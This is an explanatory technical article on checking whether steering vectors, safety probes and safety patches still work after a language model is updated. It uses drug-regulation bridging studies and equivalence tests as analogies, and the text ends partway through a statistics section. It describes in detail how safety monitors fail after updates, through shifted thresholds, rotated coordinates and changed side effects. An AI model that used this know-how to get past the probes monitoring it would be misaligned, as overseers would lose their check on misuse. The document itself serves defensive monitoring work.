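# Validating steering vectors, probes and safety patches before carrying them to a new model version

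## Steering vectors, probes and safety patches, and what changes when a model is updated

Steering vectors, probes and safety patches are small additions to a large language model that change or monitor its behaviour without fully retraining it. A steering vector shifts the model's internal state in a chosen direction. A probe reads that state and flags signs of, for example, a request for help with a cyberattack. A safety patch corrects an unsafe behaviour with a small change to the model's weights or an add-on module. Developers and researchers test these additions on one version of a model, and when a new version replaces it, someone has to decide how far the old test results still apply. Drug regulators face a similar decision when a medicine tested in one population goes on sale in another, and they have formal rules for it.

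### Activations and layers

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to its values. The list at a given layer is called the *activation* (papers also call it the hidden state or the residual stream), and its length is the model's width. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, gives 32 layers and a width of 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 64 layers and a width of 5,120 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Activations change with every prompt, while the weights, the numbers set during training, change only when someone updates the model.

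Activations are useful in practice because many properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in activation space. For instance, harmful requests tend to produce activations in a different region from harmless ones. One can measure where an activation falls along the line between the two averages, or push it along that line. A single direction is an approximation, though, and *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which refusal takes up several dimensions.

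### The three interventions

The commonest recipe for a steering vector is a difference in means. One runs the model on prompts that bring out a behaviour and on prompts that do not, averages the activations of each group at one layer, and subtracts. At inference time, when the model is generating text, one adds a multiple of the result to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the steering strength. A negative α moves h in the direction opposite to v. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this lets an operator suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced. Steering does not change the weights, and *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes its usual role as controlling a frozen model.

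The layer and the strength are also part of the intervention, and both are tuned on one particular model. For methods that add a vector, Siu and colleagues searched layers between a quarter and four fifths of the way up the model and whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. They discarded combinations that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, then kept the one that worked best on validation data.

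Suppose a toy model has two-dimensional activations that average (3, 2) over the requests it refuses and (1, 1) over those it answers. The difference, (2, 1), is a steering vector towards refusal. If a new, harmless request produces the activation (1, 2), adding the vector at strength 0.5 moves the activation to (2, 2.5). Adding it at strength 2 instead moves the activation to (5, 4), well past the average for refused requests.

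A linear probe reads the same point without changing it. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, sums the results, and raises an alarm if the sum reaches a threshold. With weights (2, −1) and a threshold of 4, a harmful request at (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and trips the alarm, while the harmless request at (1, 2) scores 0 and passes. If steering at strength 2 is applied before the probe, the harmless request moves to (5, 4), scores 6 and also trips the alarm. Two interventions on the same model can therefore interfere in a way that testing each separately would miss.

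Fitting a probe means choosing the weights so that labelled harmful and harmless examples score as differently as possible. Probes can be more elaborate than a weighted sum. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one with about 350,000 parameters for Beam-501B-A23B, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe scores every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation.

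Probes are already used in production. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. Because the model computes its activations anyway, the only extra computation is the probe itself. Anthropic screens all traffic in its production system with a linear probe and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Less is publicly known about what developers do with a probe when the underlying model changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) state that their study assumes the model is replaced while the probe stays unchanged.

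In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) describe one kind of safety patch, a set of 50 trained artificial tokens that the operator places in front of every input. For Llama-2-7B, these add 0.003% to the parameter count. The tokens are trained on a safer reference model's answers, first to make the original model reproduce those answers and then to make it prefer them over its own. Arif and colleagues present the patch as a stopgap until the next major release, which vendors typically put out once or twice a year.

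Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, change the weights instead. They extract a safety direction once from an aligned base model and turn it into a rank-one update, which is a change to a weight matrix equal to the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this takes 8,192 numbers instead of almost 17 million. An operator can attach the patch to many models fine-tuned from the base and detach it again. The method is closely related to steering, since one can apply a steering direction at inference or write it into the weights, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points out.

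### Error rates and AUROC

At a given threshold, a probe's *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful examples it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless examples it flags. These two rates are the probe's operating point. Developers usually fix the false-positive rate first because most traffic is harmless, and even a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of benign validation traces, and at that threshold the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test data.

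*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose four harmless requests score 0, 1, 2 and 5, and four harmful ones score 3, 4, 6 and 7. Flagging scores of 4 or higher catches three of the four harmful requests and wrongly flags one of the four harmless ones. The harmful request scores higher in 14 of the 16 harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

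If an update moves every activation in the toy model by (1, 0), the probe, with weights (2, −1), scores every request 2 higher. The order of the requests does not change, so the AUROC is still 0.875, but two in four harmless requests now reach the threshold, which doubles the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim point out that AUROC does not take the threshold into account, so it cannot show whether an update has changed the operating point.

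### Six kinds of update

The table orders updates by how much of the model they can alter. This order is only a rough guide to damage, since a small update may move the direction that a probe reads.

| Update | What changes | Example | Do layers and width still match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Precision of the stored weights | Gemma-2-2B-it, from 16 bits to 8 or 4 | Yes |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | Small matrices added to the weights | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a rank-16 adapter | Yes |
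| Post-training stage | Potentially every weight | OLMo 2 7B, from one training stage to the next | Yes |
| Version increment | Weights, often settings and prompt format too | Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Often, but check |
| Distillation | Weights of the student model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | With the student's own base, yes; with the teacher, generally no |
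| New pretraining or architecture | Everything | Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 | Often no |

Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits so the model is cheaper to run. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. At rank 16 and a width of 4,096, the two matrices contain about 131,000 numbers in total. An operator can keep them separate or merge them into the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested both kinds of update and found that quantization mostly preserved the AUROC of frozen probes, while fine-tuning often did not.

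After pretraining a model on bulk text, developers usually post-train it with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then some mixture of reinforcement learning and preference training on better and worse answers, often using direct preference optimization (DPO). *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the public checkpoints of several open models, and the order of these stages varies among them. Preference training comes before reinforcement learning for OLMo 2 7B and after it for Apertus 1.5 8B. OLMo 3 7B has separate "Think" and "Instruct" lines that start from the same base, so an intervention validated on that base has more than one possible successor.

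Version increments are the messiest category because a step from 3 to 3.1 doesn't show how much has changed. Shire and Kim chose pairs of checkpoints with equal parameter counts and widths, but seven of their eighteen numbered pairs still differed in configuration. Llama 3.1 raised the maximum input length from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. Version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct removed the sliding window, which had limited how far back the model could attend, and changed how token positions are encoded. Qwen2.5 changed Qwen2's default system prompt, the instructions that the chat format inserts before the user's message. A probe can therefore receive different activations for the same user prompt partly because the model's full input has changed.

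In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher. When reusing a vector, the model the student started from matters more than the name it was released under. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes students that started as Qwen and Llama models and then trained for two or three passes over 800,000 examples. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) notes that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student keeps the 28 layers and the width of 3,584 of Qwen2.5-7B, so an old vector from the Qwen base will fit it. A vector from the teacher, the much larger DeepSeek-R1, comes from a different network.

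New pretraining starts from fresh weights, and developers often redesign the network at the same time. The dense models in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) have 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) keeps a 12-billion model, changes the other sizes, and adds a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately stayed close to Olmo 3 7B, but they still replaced the attention mechanism with a recurrent one in three quarters of the layers and cut the number of heads, the parallel units inside a layer, from 32 to 30.

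An old vector can't be reused in a model with a different width, because a list of 4,096 numbers can't be added to a list of 5,120. Matching widths make the addition possible, but they don't guarantee that the vector will still work. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared models with the same architecture that had been trained separately from different random starting points, and found that their internal coordinates differed by what looked like a random rotation. In the toy model, a quarter turn moves the harmful request from (3, 1) to (−1, 3) and the harmless one from (1, 2) to (−2, 1). The old probe now gives both requests a score of −5. They are as far apart as before, but the probe can't distinguish them because it no longer measures along the line that separates them.

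McCann tested transfer between models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a dictionary of features. An autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than a constant average would. A single fitted rotation restored nearly all of its original performance. These networks were tiny, the larger of them with 70 million parameters, and nobody has shown that separately trained frontier models differ mainly by a rotation. Still, the failure without the rotation shows that equal layer counts and widths do not give two models a shared coordinate system.

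### Carrying the artefact and carrying the evidence

"Carrying over" an intervention can mean reusing the *artefact*, by loading the same vector, probe or patch onto the successor, or reusing the *evidence*, by relying on test results from the source model instead of running the tests on the successor.

An artefact can be carried to a new model without the evidence for it, and the evidence can be carried over without the artefact. Someone who loads an old steering vector onto a new model and repeats every test is reusing only the artefact. If they instead build a new vector by the old recipe and deploy it because the old one tested well, they are relying on the old evidence for a different artefact. This second case is easy to overlook because re-deriving a vector seems cautious. The new vector does fit the new model's coordinates, but its side effects haven't been tested, because the earlier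 tests were run on the old vector.

Those tests matter because the same method can have different side effects on different models. Siu and colleagues applied the same five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and measured the effects on behaviours they had not meant to change. Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' political answers, with shifts ranging from 25% to the right to 28% to the left. These models come from three different families, and successive versions of one model may well resemble each other more. Han and Takahashi found milder differences between models with their patch. It improved safety scores on models descended from Llama-3.2-1B with little change in needless refusals or general ability, but the trade-off was sharper on a Qwen3 lineage.

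An operator also cannot rely on comparing the new vector with the old one to predict how the new one will affect the model. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reviews work in which the similarity of two vectors predicted steering outcomes poorly, and in which vectors made geometrically independent still interfered with each other's behaviours. Researchers have mostly measured side effects on the model in question, after steering it.

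Only some of the work of developing a probe can be reused for a new model. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on more than a million labelled passages. They ran recorded conversations through Beam to obtain its activations, including conversations that other models had originally produced, so much of the labelled text could be reused for a successor. Their performance results could not be reused, because they describe one probe, at one threshold, on one model. These results are the 93.1% detection rate and the estimate, from replayed attacks on Beam, that the probe would cut the attackers' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%.

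Published evidence already comes from several model versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind Anthropic's system, examines design choices with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. In Anthropic's announcement, the 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and the computing overhead is for Claude Opus 4.0. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was deploying new probes alongside Claude Opus 4.6. Drawing on several models is reasonable, since re-running every test for every release would be slow and expensive. Drug regulators similarly accept data from an old population when a limited *bridging study* connects it to the new one.

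## Bridging studies: extending drug evidence to a new population

Regulators used to ask companies to repeat all or much of their foreign clinical work before selling a medicine in a new region, because they worried that the medicine might act differently in the local population. In 1998 the European Union, Japan and the United States adopted a common guideline, known as E5, on when foreign evidence is enough. They wrote it through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), a joint body of regulators and drug-industry associations. The European text, EMA's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), starts from the premise that a company need not repeat its entire clinical programme. The American edition, FDA's *Guidance on Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), has the same content and does not bind the agency or the public.

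E5 divides "ethnic factors" into intrinsic factors, such as genes, age, body weight and organ function, and extrinsic ones, such as diet, smoking, medical practice and the way local doctors run trials. When a language model is updated, new weights resemble an intrinsic change, while a new default system prompt, like the one Qwen2.5 introduced, is closer to an extrinsic one.

A *bridging study* is an additional study in the new region that gives a regulator enough data on effect, safety or dose to extend the foreign results to the local population. Two assessments come first, and they sometimes make the study unnecessary.

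### Completeness and sensitivity

The regulator first checks whether the original data meet its own standards, wherever they were collected. The data must cover the drug's pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes it), pharmacodynamics (how the effect depends on dose or concentration), efficacy and safety. The trials must have suitable controls and use endpoints and diagnostic definitions that the new region accepts. The company must also supply pharmacokinetic data from people representative of the new region's population, though it may collect these data abroad.

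If the original evidence is incomplete, the regulator can require more trials, for example in patients with kidney disease. E5 separates these trials from bridging, although one trial can serve both purposes. The distinction is useful for AI too. Suppose developers tested a steering vector at only one strength, and its effect is weaker on the successor. They can't tell from the old data whether a higher strength would be safe, because they never measured the dose-response curve. A small bridging study on the successor wouldn't fill that gap, because it only extends existing evidence.

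The next consideration is the drug's sensitivity, meaning how likely it is to behave differently in different populations. A steep dose-response curve raises sensitivity because a modest difference in blood concentration makes a large difference in effect. Rosuvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, has a fairly flat curve for efficacy. In *Randomized Dose-Response Study of Rosuvastatin in Japanese Patients With Hypercholesterolemia*, Saito, Goto and colleagues (2003) gave 112 patients a placebo or one of six doses between 1 and 40 mg. The lowest dose cut LDL cholesterol by 36%, and each doubling of the dose added only about 5 percentage points.

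*FDA Issues Public Health Advisory on Rosuvastatin (Crestor)* reports that blood levels of rosuvastatin were about twice as high in Asian people living in the United States as in a Caucasian control group. If doubling the blood level is like doubling the dose, this difference should change the cholesterol result by about 5 points. Even so, the new US label advised doctors to consider starting Asian patients at 5 mg. PharmGKB's *Annotation of Swissmedic Label for rosuvastatin and ABCG2, SLCO1B1* records that the Swiss label rules out the 40 mg dose for Asian patients. Presumably the worry was side effects. Under E5, a flat curve is reassuring only if it is flat for both efficacy and safety.

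Sensitivity also rises when the body processes a drug through an enzyme that varies genetically. Clopidogrel, which stops blood platelets from clumping, becomes active only after the enzyme CYP2C19 converts it. *PHILO*, an editorial on an East Asian drug trial (Sarma and O'Donoghue, 2015), gives the prevalence of a loss-of-function variant as 65% in East Asian patients and 30% in Caucasian patients.

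The table below is an analogy. Its first two columns come from E5, mostly from Appendix D, and the third contains proposed measurements for a steering vector, probe or safety patch. Only experiments on updated models can show whether these measurements predict failure.

| Raises a drug's sensitivity | Lowers it | Analogous measurement for an AI intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Steep effect curve near the recommended dose | Flat curve | Change in behaviour and side effects when steering strength changes by 10% |
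| Narrow therapeutic range | Wide range | Gap between the lowest strength that works and the highest with tolerable side effects |
| Breakdown mainly through one pathway | Little breakdown, or several pathways | Reliance on one layer: performance lost when that layer is left out |
| Breakdown by a genetically variable enzyme | None listed | Whether the update trained the model on the monitored or steered behaviour |
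| Nonlinear pharmacokinetics | Linear pharmacokinetics | Whether the shift in later layers grows in proportion to steering strength |
| Inactive until the body converts it | None listed | Effect remaining when the model's own refusal mechanism is disabled |
| Absorption that varies widely between people | High absorption | Spread of results across topics, languages and prompt styles |
| Frequent use alongside other medicines | Little potential for interactions | Change in results when other vectors or probes are active |
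| None listed | Local rather than body-wide action | Share of ordinary prompts whose answers change |
| High likelihood of inappropriate use | Little potential for it | Performance lost under deliberate attack |

A vector's usable range matters because the same strength can have a different effect on the successor. Suppose operators normally apply two vectors at strength 3, and one works acceptably from 1 to 6 but the other only from 2.5 to 3.5. If the successor's activations are 40% longer, and a vector's effect depends on its size relative to the activation, then strength 3 on the successor acts like strength 3/1.4, or about 2.1, on the source model. That is within the first vector's range but below the second's, so only the first still works, even though both looked equally good at strength 3 before the update.

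The relevance of the row on variable enzymes depends on the new population as well as the drug. The enzyme CYP2C19 matters for bridging because its variants are more common in some populations than in others. Similarly, a probe that detects cyberattack requests is probably more likely to fail after an update that trains the model to refuse those requests than after one that improves the model's French.

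According to E5, no single property predicts a drug's relative sensitivity, and the type of bridging study is "ultimately a matter of judgment", so adding up the rows into a score would be a mistake.

### Choosing the study and reading the result

A company can skip a bridging study if its drug is insensitive and the two regions have similar medical practice and trial conduct. It may also skip one for a sensitive drug if the populations are similar and doctors have enough experience with related drugs.

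A pharmacodynamic study may be enough if the populations differ and the drug is sensitive to those differences, but medical practice is similar and the drug class is familiar. It measures a pharmacological effect that should reflect the drug's activity, such as a change in blood pressure, rather than waiting for heart attacks or deaths. This is quicker, but it depends on the measured effect being a good surrogate for those outcomes.

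Regulators usually want a controlled clinical trial if the dose is in doubt, they have little experience with trials from the foreign region, medical practice differs, or the drug class is unfamiliar. They also generally want one if pharmacodynamic data already point to a difference in response. A difference in blood levels alone is less serious because changing the dose may correct it.

Familiarity with the drug class therefore counts as evidence. A developer who has carried a dozen similar probes through similar updates has some evidence of the same kind, provided they recorded the failures as well as the successes.

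One successful trial is usually enough to extend drug evidence to a new population. Japan approved 26 drug applications through bridging between 1999 and 2003, including five for triptans, which treat migraine (Shimazawa, Ando and colleagues, 2006, *Development of Triptans in Japan*). Some of the companies ran a placebo-controlled dose-response study and others ran a placebo-controlled phase III trial. Bridging reduced the number of trials or patients they needed.

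E5 describes four possible results:

- If dose response, safety and efficacy are similar in the new region, the foreign data carry over.
- If safety and efficacy are similar at a different dose, the data will often carry over with that dose, provided the company can justify it, for example with pharmacokinetic data.
- If the study is too small to confirm the pattern of side effects, the company may have to collect more safety data.
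- If the study fails to verify safety and efficacy, the company needs further clinical trials.

Small studies are a particular problem for safety because they can miss rare events. E5 says that assessing serious adverse events in the 1% range generally takes about 300 patients. If an event strikes 1% of patients, the chance of seeing none in 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Anthropic reported a needless-refusal rate of 0.05% for its production classifier. At that rate, a test would need about 6,000 harmless prompts to have the same 95% chance of catching at least one needless refusal. Running that many prompts is practical with a language model, but a bridging test with 200 would usually find no needless refusals.

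Differences in a drug's safety between populations can also be serious. *Analysis and enhancement of risk management for ethnic differences in antineoplastic drugs* cites reports that the cancer drug gefitinib caused interstitial lung disease more often in Japan than overseas.

### Prasugrel in Japan

Prasugrel, an antiplatelet drug for patients receiving stents, was introduced in Japan at a much lower dose than the one tested abroad. In the large foreign trial, TRITON-TIMI 38, patients on prasugrel took 60 mg at first and then 10 mg a day. *Risk of bleeding and repeated bleeding events in prasugrel-treated patients* (Nishikawa, Isshiki and colleagues, 2017) reviews the trial's results. Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke affected 9.9% of patients on prasugrel and 12.1% on clopidogrel. The hazard ratio, which compares the event rates in the two groups, was 0.81 (95% confidence interval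 0.73 to 0.90). Major bleeding was more common on prasugrel, at 2.4% against 1.8%.

There were good reasons not to use the same dose in Japan. Too little platelet inhibition allows clots and too much causes bleeding, so the usable range is limited. Sarma and O'Donoghue describe early studies in which Asian volunteers had higher blood levels of the drug's active form and stronger platelet inhibition than Caucasian volunteers, even after the researchers adjusted for body weight.

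A Japanese phase II trial then compared lower doses. After a first dose of 20 mg, patients under 75 who weighed more than 50 kg took 3.75 or 5 mg a day, while older or lighter patients took 2.5 or 3.75 mg. Others in each group took clopidogrel for comparison. Bleeding rates were similar across the treatments. Both doses inhibited platelets sufficiently in the younger, heavier patients, but only 3.75 mg did so in the older or lighter patients, so that dose alone suited both groups.

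*Efficacy and Safety of Adjusted-Dose Prasugrel Compared With Clopidogrel in Japanese Patients* (Saito, Isshiki and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial of that dose in 1,363 people. Major cardiovascular events occurred in 9.4% of patients on prasugrel and 11.8% on clopidogrel, and major bleeding occurred in 1.9% and 2.2%, respectively. Japan approved the lower dose. These trials fit E5's definition of bridging studies, whether or not they were labelled that way, and they match its second result, a similar profile at a different dose.

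The Japanese evidence looks weak on its own. The hazard ratio was 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 1.07, so the trial did not show that prasugrel was better than clopidogrel. The case for approval makes more sense when the result is read with TRITON-TIMI 38, and the purpose of bridging is to combine evidence in this way. The lower dose also did not remove every difference in safety. Nishikawa and colleagues report that bleeding of any kind, most of it less serious, affected 49.8% of patients on prasugrel and 36.4% on clopidogrel.

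### Changing the product or changing the recipient

Bioequivalence studies, another way to extend drug evidence, are easy to confuse with bridging studies. They test a changed product in the same people. *Bioequivalence Study For Orally-Disintegrating Tablet Of Sildenafil*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, compares a new dissolving tablet with the existing Japanese Viagra tablet in 53 healthy Japanese men. For a comparison of the same products, MedPath lists a crossover design, in which each participant takes every version, and total exposure in the blood as a primary outcome. If both versions deliver the same amount of the drug into the same people's blood, there is little reason to expect their effects to differ.

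A bridging study tests the same drug in a new population. Equal blood levels are less reassuring than they would be within one population, because the new population may respond differently to the same level. E5 gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure less in Black patients.

Carrying a steering vector to a successor model is like giving the same drug to a new population, because the vector is identical but the model is different. Checking that the file loaded correctly, or that the vector shifts activations by the same distance as before, shows only that the successor received the same dose. Bioequivalence would be the better comparison if an engineer rewrote a probe to run faster on the same model.

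When a vector is re-derived on the new model version, both the vector and the model are different, as when a company launches a new drug formulation in a new country. A bridging study alone doesn't cover that case because it relies on the drug being unchanged.

### The premises of the bridging argument

E5 does not set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it from five premises:

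1. The original evidence is complete.
2. The product is unchanged.
3. The relevant differences between the old and new recipients are known.
4. The influence of those differences on the response is understood.
5. The endpoint in the bridging study predicts the outcome that matters.

If all five hold and the bridging study gives similar results, the original evidence applies to the new recipients at the dose the study supports.

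A difference between populations can count as understood before anyone has found its mechanism. *Rosuvastatin pharmacokinetics and pharmacogenetics in white and Asian subjects* compared people who all lived in Singapore, which largely ruled out environment as an explanation, and still found higher blood levels of the drug in Chinese, Malay and Indian participants than in white participants. Variants of the first gene the researchers examined did not explain the difference. Doctors can still lower the dose once they know how much exposure rises. Similarly, measuring how a steering vector's strength affects the new model version's behaviour might be enough, without a theory of what the update changed.

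Ticagrelor, another antiplatelet drug, is a case where the argument is in doubt. The global PLATO trial had found fewer cardiovascular events on ticagrelor than on clopidogrel, with a hazard ratio of 0.84, but it included no patients from Japan. Regulators asked for a trial in East Asia. *Ticagrelor vs. Clopidogrel in Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese Patients*, by Goto, Huang and colleagues, reports the PHILO trial, which was designed to mirror PLATO in 801 patients. The hazard ratio in PHILO was 1.47, with an interval from 0.88 to 2.44, so the estimate favored clopidogrel but the interval did not exclude a benefit from ticagrelor. Ticagrelor had inhibited platelets more strongly than clopidogrel in the Japanese patients, as the investigators expected, but the trial did not show better outcomes.

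Most of the reversal came from the comparison group, which took clopidogrel. Its event rate was 11.7% in PLATO but only 6.3% in PHILO, while the rate on ticagrelor was similar in both trials (9.8% and 9.0%). The known genetic difference between the populations would have suggested the opposite, since more East Asian patients carry the variant that impairs clopidogrel, but its influence on the outcome was not understood. Chance may also explain much of the result, because PHILO recorded only 61 events and its ticagrelor group had more risk factors. The lesson for a model update is to measure the successor with and without the intervention, because comparing the steered successor only with the steered source model would confuse a change in the vector's effect with a change in the model's baseline.

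The endpoint also measured something different in practice. Both trials counted a rise in cardiac enzymes after a stent procedure as a heart attack, even without symptoms, but such events made up about 20% of heart attacks in PLATO and 83% among PHILO's Japanese patients. An unchanged refusal benchmark could likewise measure something different if a successor model declined requests in wording that the scoring script did not match.

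In May 2016 a Japanese advisory committee put ticagrelor's approval on hold, according to Pharma Japan's *AZ’s Ticagrelor, Boehringer’s Triple Combo Fail to Clear MHLW Advisory Panel* (2016). Japan later approved the drug, but by 2022 its indication for acute coronary disease covered only patients for whom other antiplatelet drugs were difficult to use, according to *Summary of Investigation Results* (2022) from PMDA, the country's drug regulator. PHILO probably contributed to this caution.

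Sarma and O'Donoghue concluded that trials should enrol enough patients from different regions from the start. Companies have largely moved in that direction. In PhRMA's *外資系企業における承認品目の傾向* (2025), an industry survey of foreign-owned companies' approvals in Japan, global trials were the main evidence for 45 of 72 approvals and bridging studies for only two. AI developers can copy part of this approach by validating a probe on several existing checkpoints at once, but they can't test it on a successor that nobody has trained yet, so some form of bridging will remain necessary.

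E5 also gives no number for how close two results must be, only the words "similar" and "not substantially different". In the prasugrel trial, Saito and colleagues compared point estimates. Before PHILO, Goto and colleagues calculated that even if ticagrelor worked as well as it had in PLATO, their trial could rule out only an increase in cardiovascular risk of 67% or more. Anyone bridging evidence to a new model needs to decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable and run a test large enough to detect it.

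## Equivalence tests: how to show that a difference is small enough

Drug regulators use an *equivalence test* to decide whether two versions of a medicine are similar enough. The test starts from an *equivalence margin*, which is the largest difference that the regulator will treat as negligible and is fixed before the study begins. The company then has to show that the true difference is smaller than this margin. Developers can use the same kind of test to compare two versions of a language model.

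An ordinary significance test can't show that a difference is small enough. It tests the assumption that there is no difference, and a small study often fails to reject that assumption even when the difference is large. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often take a non-significant result as proof that an effect is absent.

Suppose a developer runs 100 harmful prompts through a source model and its successor, both with the same safety patch. The successor answers six prompts that the source model refused and refuses two that the source model answered, so its refusal rate is 4 points lower. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired yes/no results, finds no significant difference (p = 0.29). But the 90% confidence interval for the change in refusal rate runs from a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 0.6, so the patch may have become much less effective.

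Now suppose the developer runs 10,000 prompts, and the successor loses 350 refusals and gains 250. The drop of 1 point is highly significant, but its interval runs only from 0.6 to 1.4 points. If the developer decided beforehand that a difference of 2 points would not matter, this test shows that the difference is small enough, which the test with 100 prompts does not show.

### Two one-sided tests

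Let Δ be the true difference and m the margin. Two versions can fail to be equivalent because Δ is −m or lower, or because it is m or higher. The *two one-sided tests* procedure (TOST) tests each of these possibilities at the 5% level and declares equivalence only if it rejects both. If D is the measured difference and s its standard error, this requires

(D + m)/s > 1.645 and (m − D)/s > 1.645

A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. Rearranging the two conditions gives

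D − 1.645s > −m and D + 1.645s < m

The left-hand sides are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval for the difference, so a result passes TOST at the 5% level exactly when the whole interval is inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% on each side.

Running two tests does not raise the risk of a false positive here, although it usually would. Δ can't be both below −m and above m, so at most one of the two possibilities is true. The procedure wrongly declares equivalence only if it rejects the true one, which happens at most 5% of the time.

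TOST has long been the standard method for comparing drug products in the United States. The current guidance is FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), which finalized a 2022 draft and replaced a 2001 version. The draft, FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), cautions that statisticians don't all agree on the best way to run the two tests on a difference between success rates, which matters for AI tests. The simple formula above works well with large samples, but a developer with few prompts should choose a more exact method before seeing the results.

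### The 80–125% limits

A bioequivalence study usually measures total exposure to a drug and its peak concentration in the blood. Analysts compare the average logarithms of these measurements for the new and old products, which gives a ratio of geometric means. The 90% confidence interval for that ratio must usually lie between 80% and 125%.

These limits are symmetric on a log scale (ln 0.8 is −0.223 and ln 1.25 is +0.223), so the result doesn't depend on which product is the reference. With limits of 80% and 120%, a new tablet that delivered 81% as much drug as the old one would be within the limits, but the old tablet, which delivered 123% as much as the new one, would be outside them if the new one were the reference.

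Because the whole interval must fit within the limits, products that pass are usually much closer than the limits require. In a study where 24 people each receive both products, and blood levels vary by about 20% between doses in the same person, the interval extends about 10% on either side of the estimate. To pass, the estimate has to fall between roughly 88% and 113%.

*Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* applies the limits of 0.80 and 1.25 to relative risks in machine-learning models for healthcare. For a safety probe, such a ratio can be misleading. If the share of harmful requests that a probe detects falls from 90% to 75%, the ratio is 0.83, which is inside the limits, but the share it misses has risen from 10% to 25%, a ratio of 2.5. A margin in percentage points avoids this problem, since a fall of 15 points in detections is also a rise of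 15 points in misses. *baymedr*, a paper on statistical software, points out that statistics can't determine how wide the margin should be, so people who understand the consequences have to set it.

### Average, population and individual bioequivalence

The 80–125% rule tests *average bioequivalence*, which compares only the means. It requires |μT − μR| ≤ ln 1.25, where μT and μR are the average log measurements of the test and reference products.

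An average can hide large changes. Imagine a new tablet that gives half of patients 50% more drug than the old one and the other half a third less. On a log scale the changes cancel exactly, and a large enough study would find the tablets equivalent on average. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) described two stricter criteria. *Population bioequivalence* also compares how much the measurements vary across the whole population:

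[(μT − μR)² + σ²T − σ²R] / σ²R ≤ θP

Here σ²T and σ²R are the total variances for the two products and θP is the limit. *Individual bioequivalence* looks at changes within each person:

[(μT − μR)² + σ²D + σ²WT − σ²WR] / σ²WR ≤ θI

The variances σ²WT and σ²WR describe how much one person's measurements vary between doses of the same product. The term σ²D measures how much the difference between the products varies from person to person, so it would be large for the imaginary tablet. (When the reference product varies little, both criteria divide by a fixed constant instead.)

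Regulators have mostly continued to compare averages. By 2022, FDA no longer used individual bioequivalence and used population bioequivalence mainly for certain laboratory studies. FDA's companion guidance for makers of generic drugs, *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), recommends the average approach for its standard study designs.

The idea behind individual bioequivalence is still useful for model updates. It compares the difference between the new and old products with the difference between two doses of the old one. Similarly, a developer can run the source model twice on the same prompts to see how often its results differ between the two runs before attributing a change to the update.

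FDA does adjust the average test for *highly variable drugs*, whose measurements vary by 30% or more within the same person. At 40% variability, the estimate in the 24-person study would have to fall between about 97% and 103%, and even two identical batches would usually fail. In its 2022 draft, FDA therefore widened the limits in proportion to the reference product's variability:

(μT − μR)² / σ²WR < (ln 1.25 / 0.25)²

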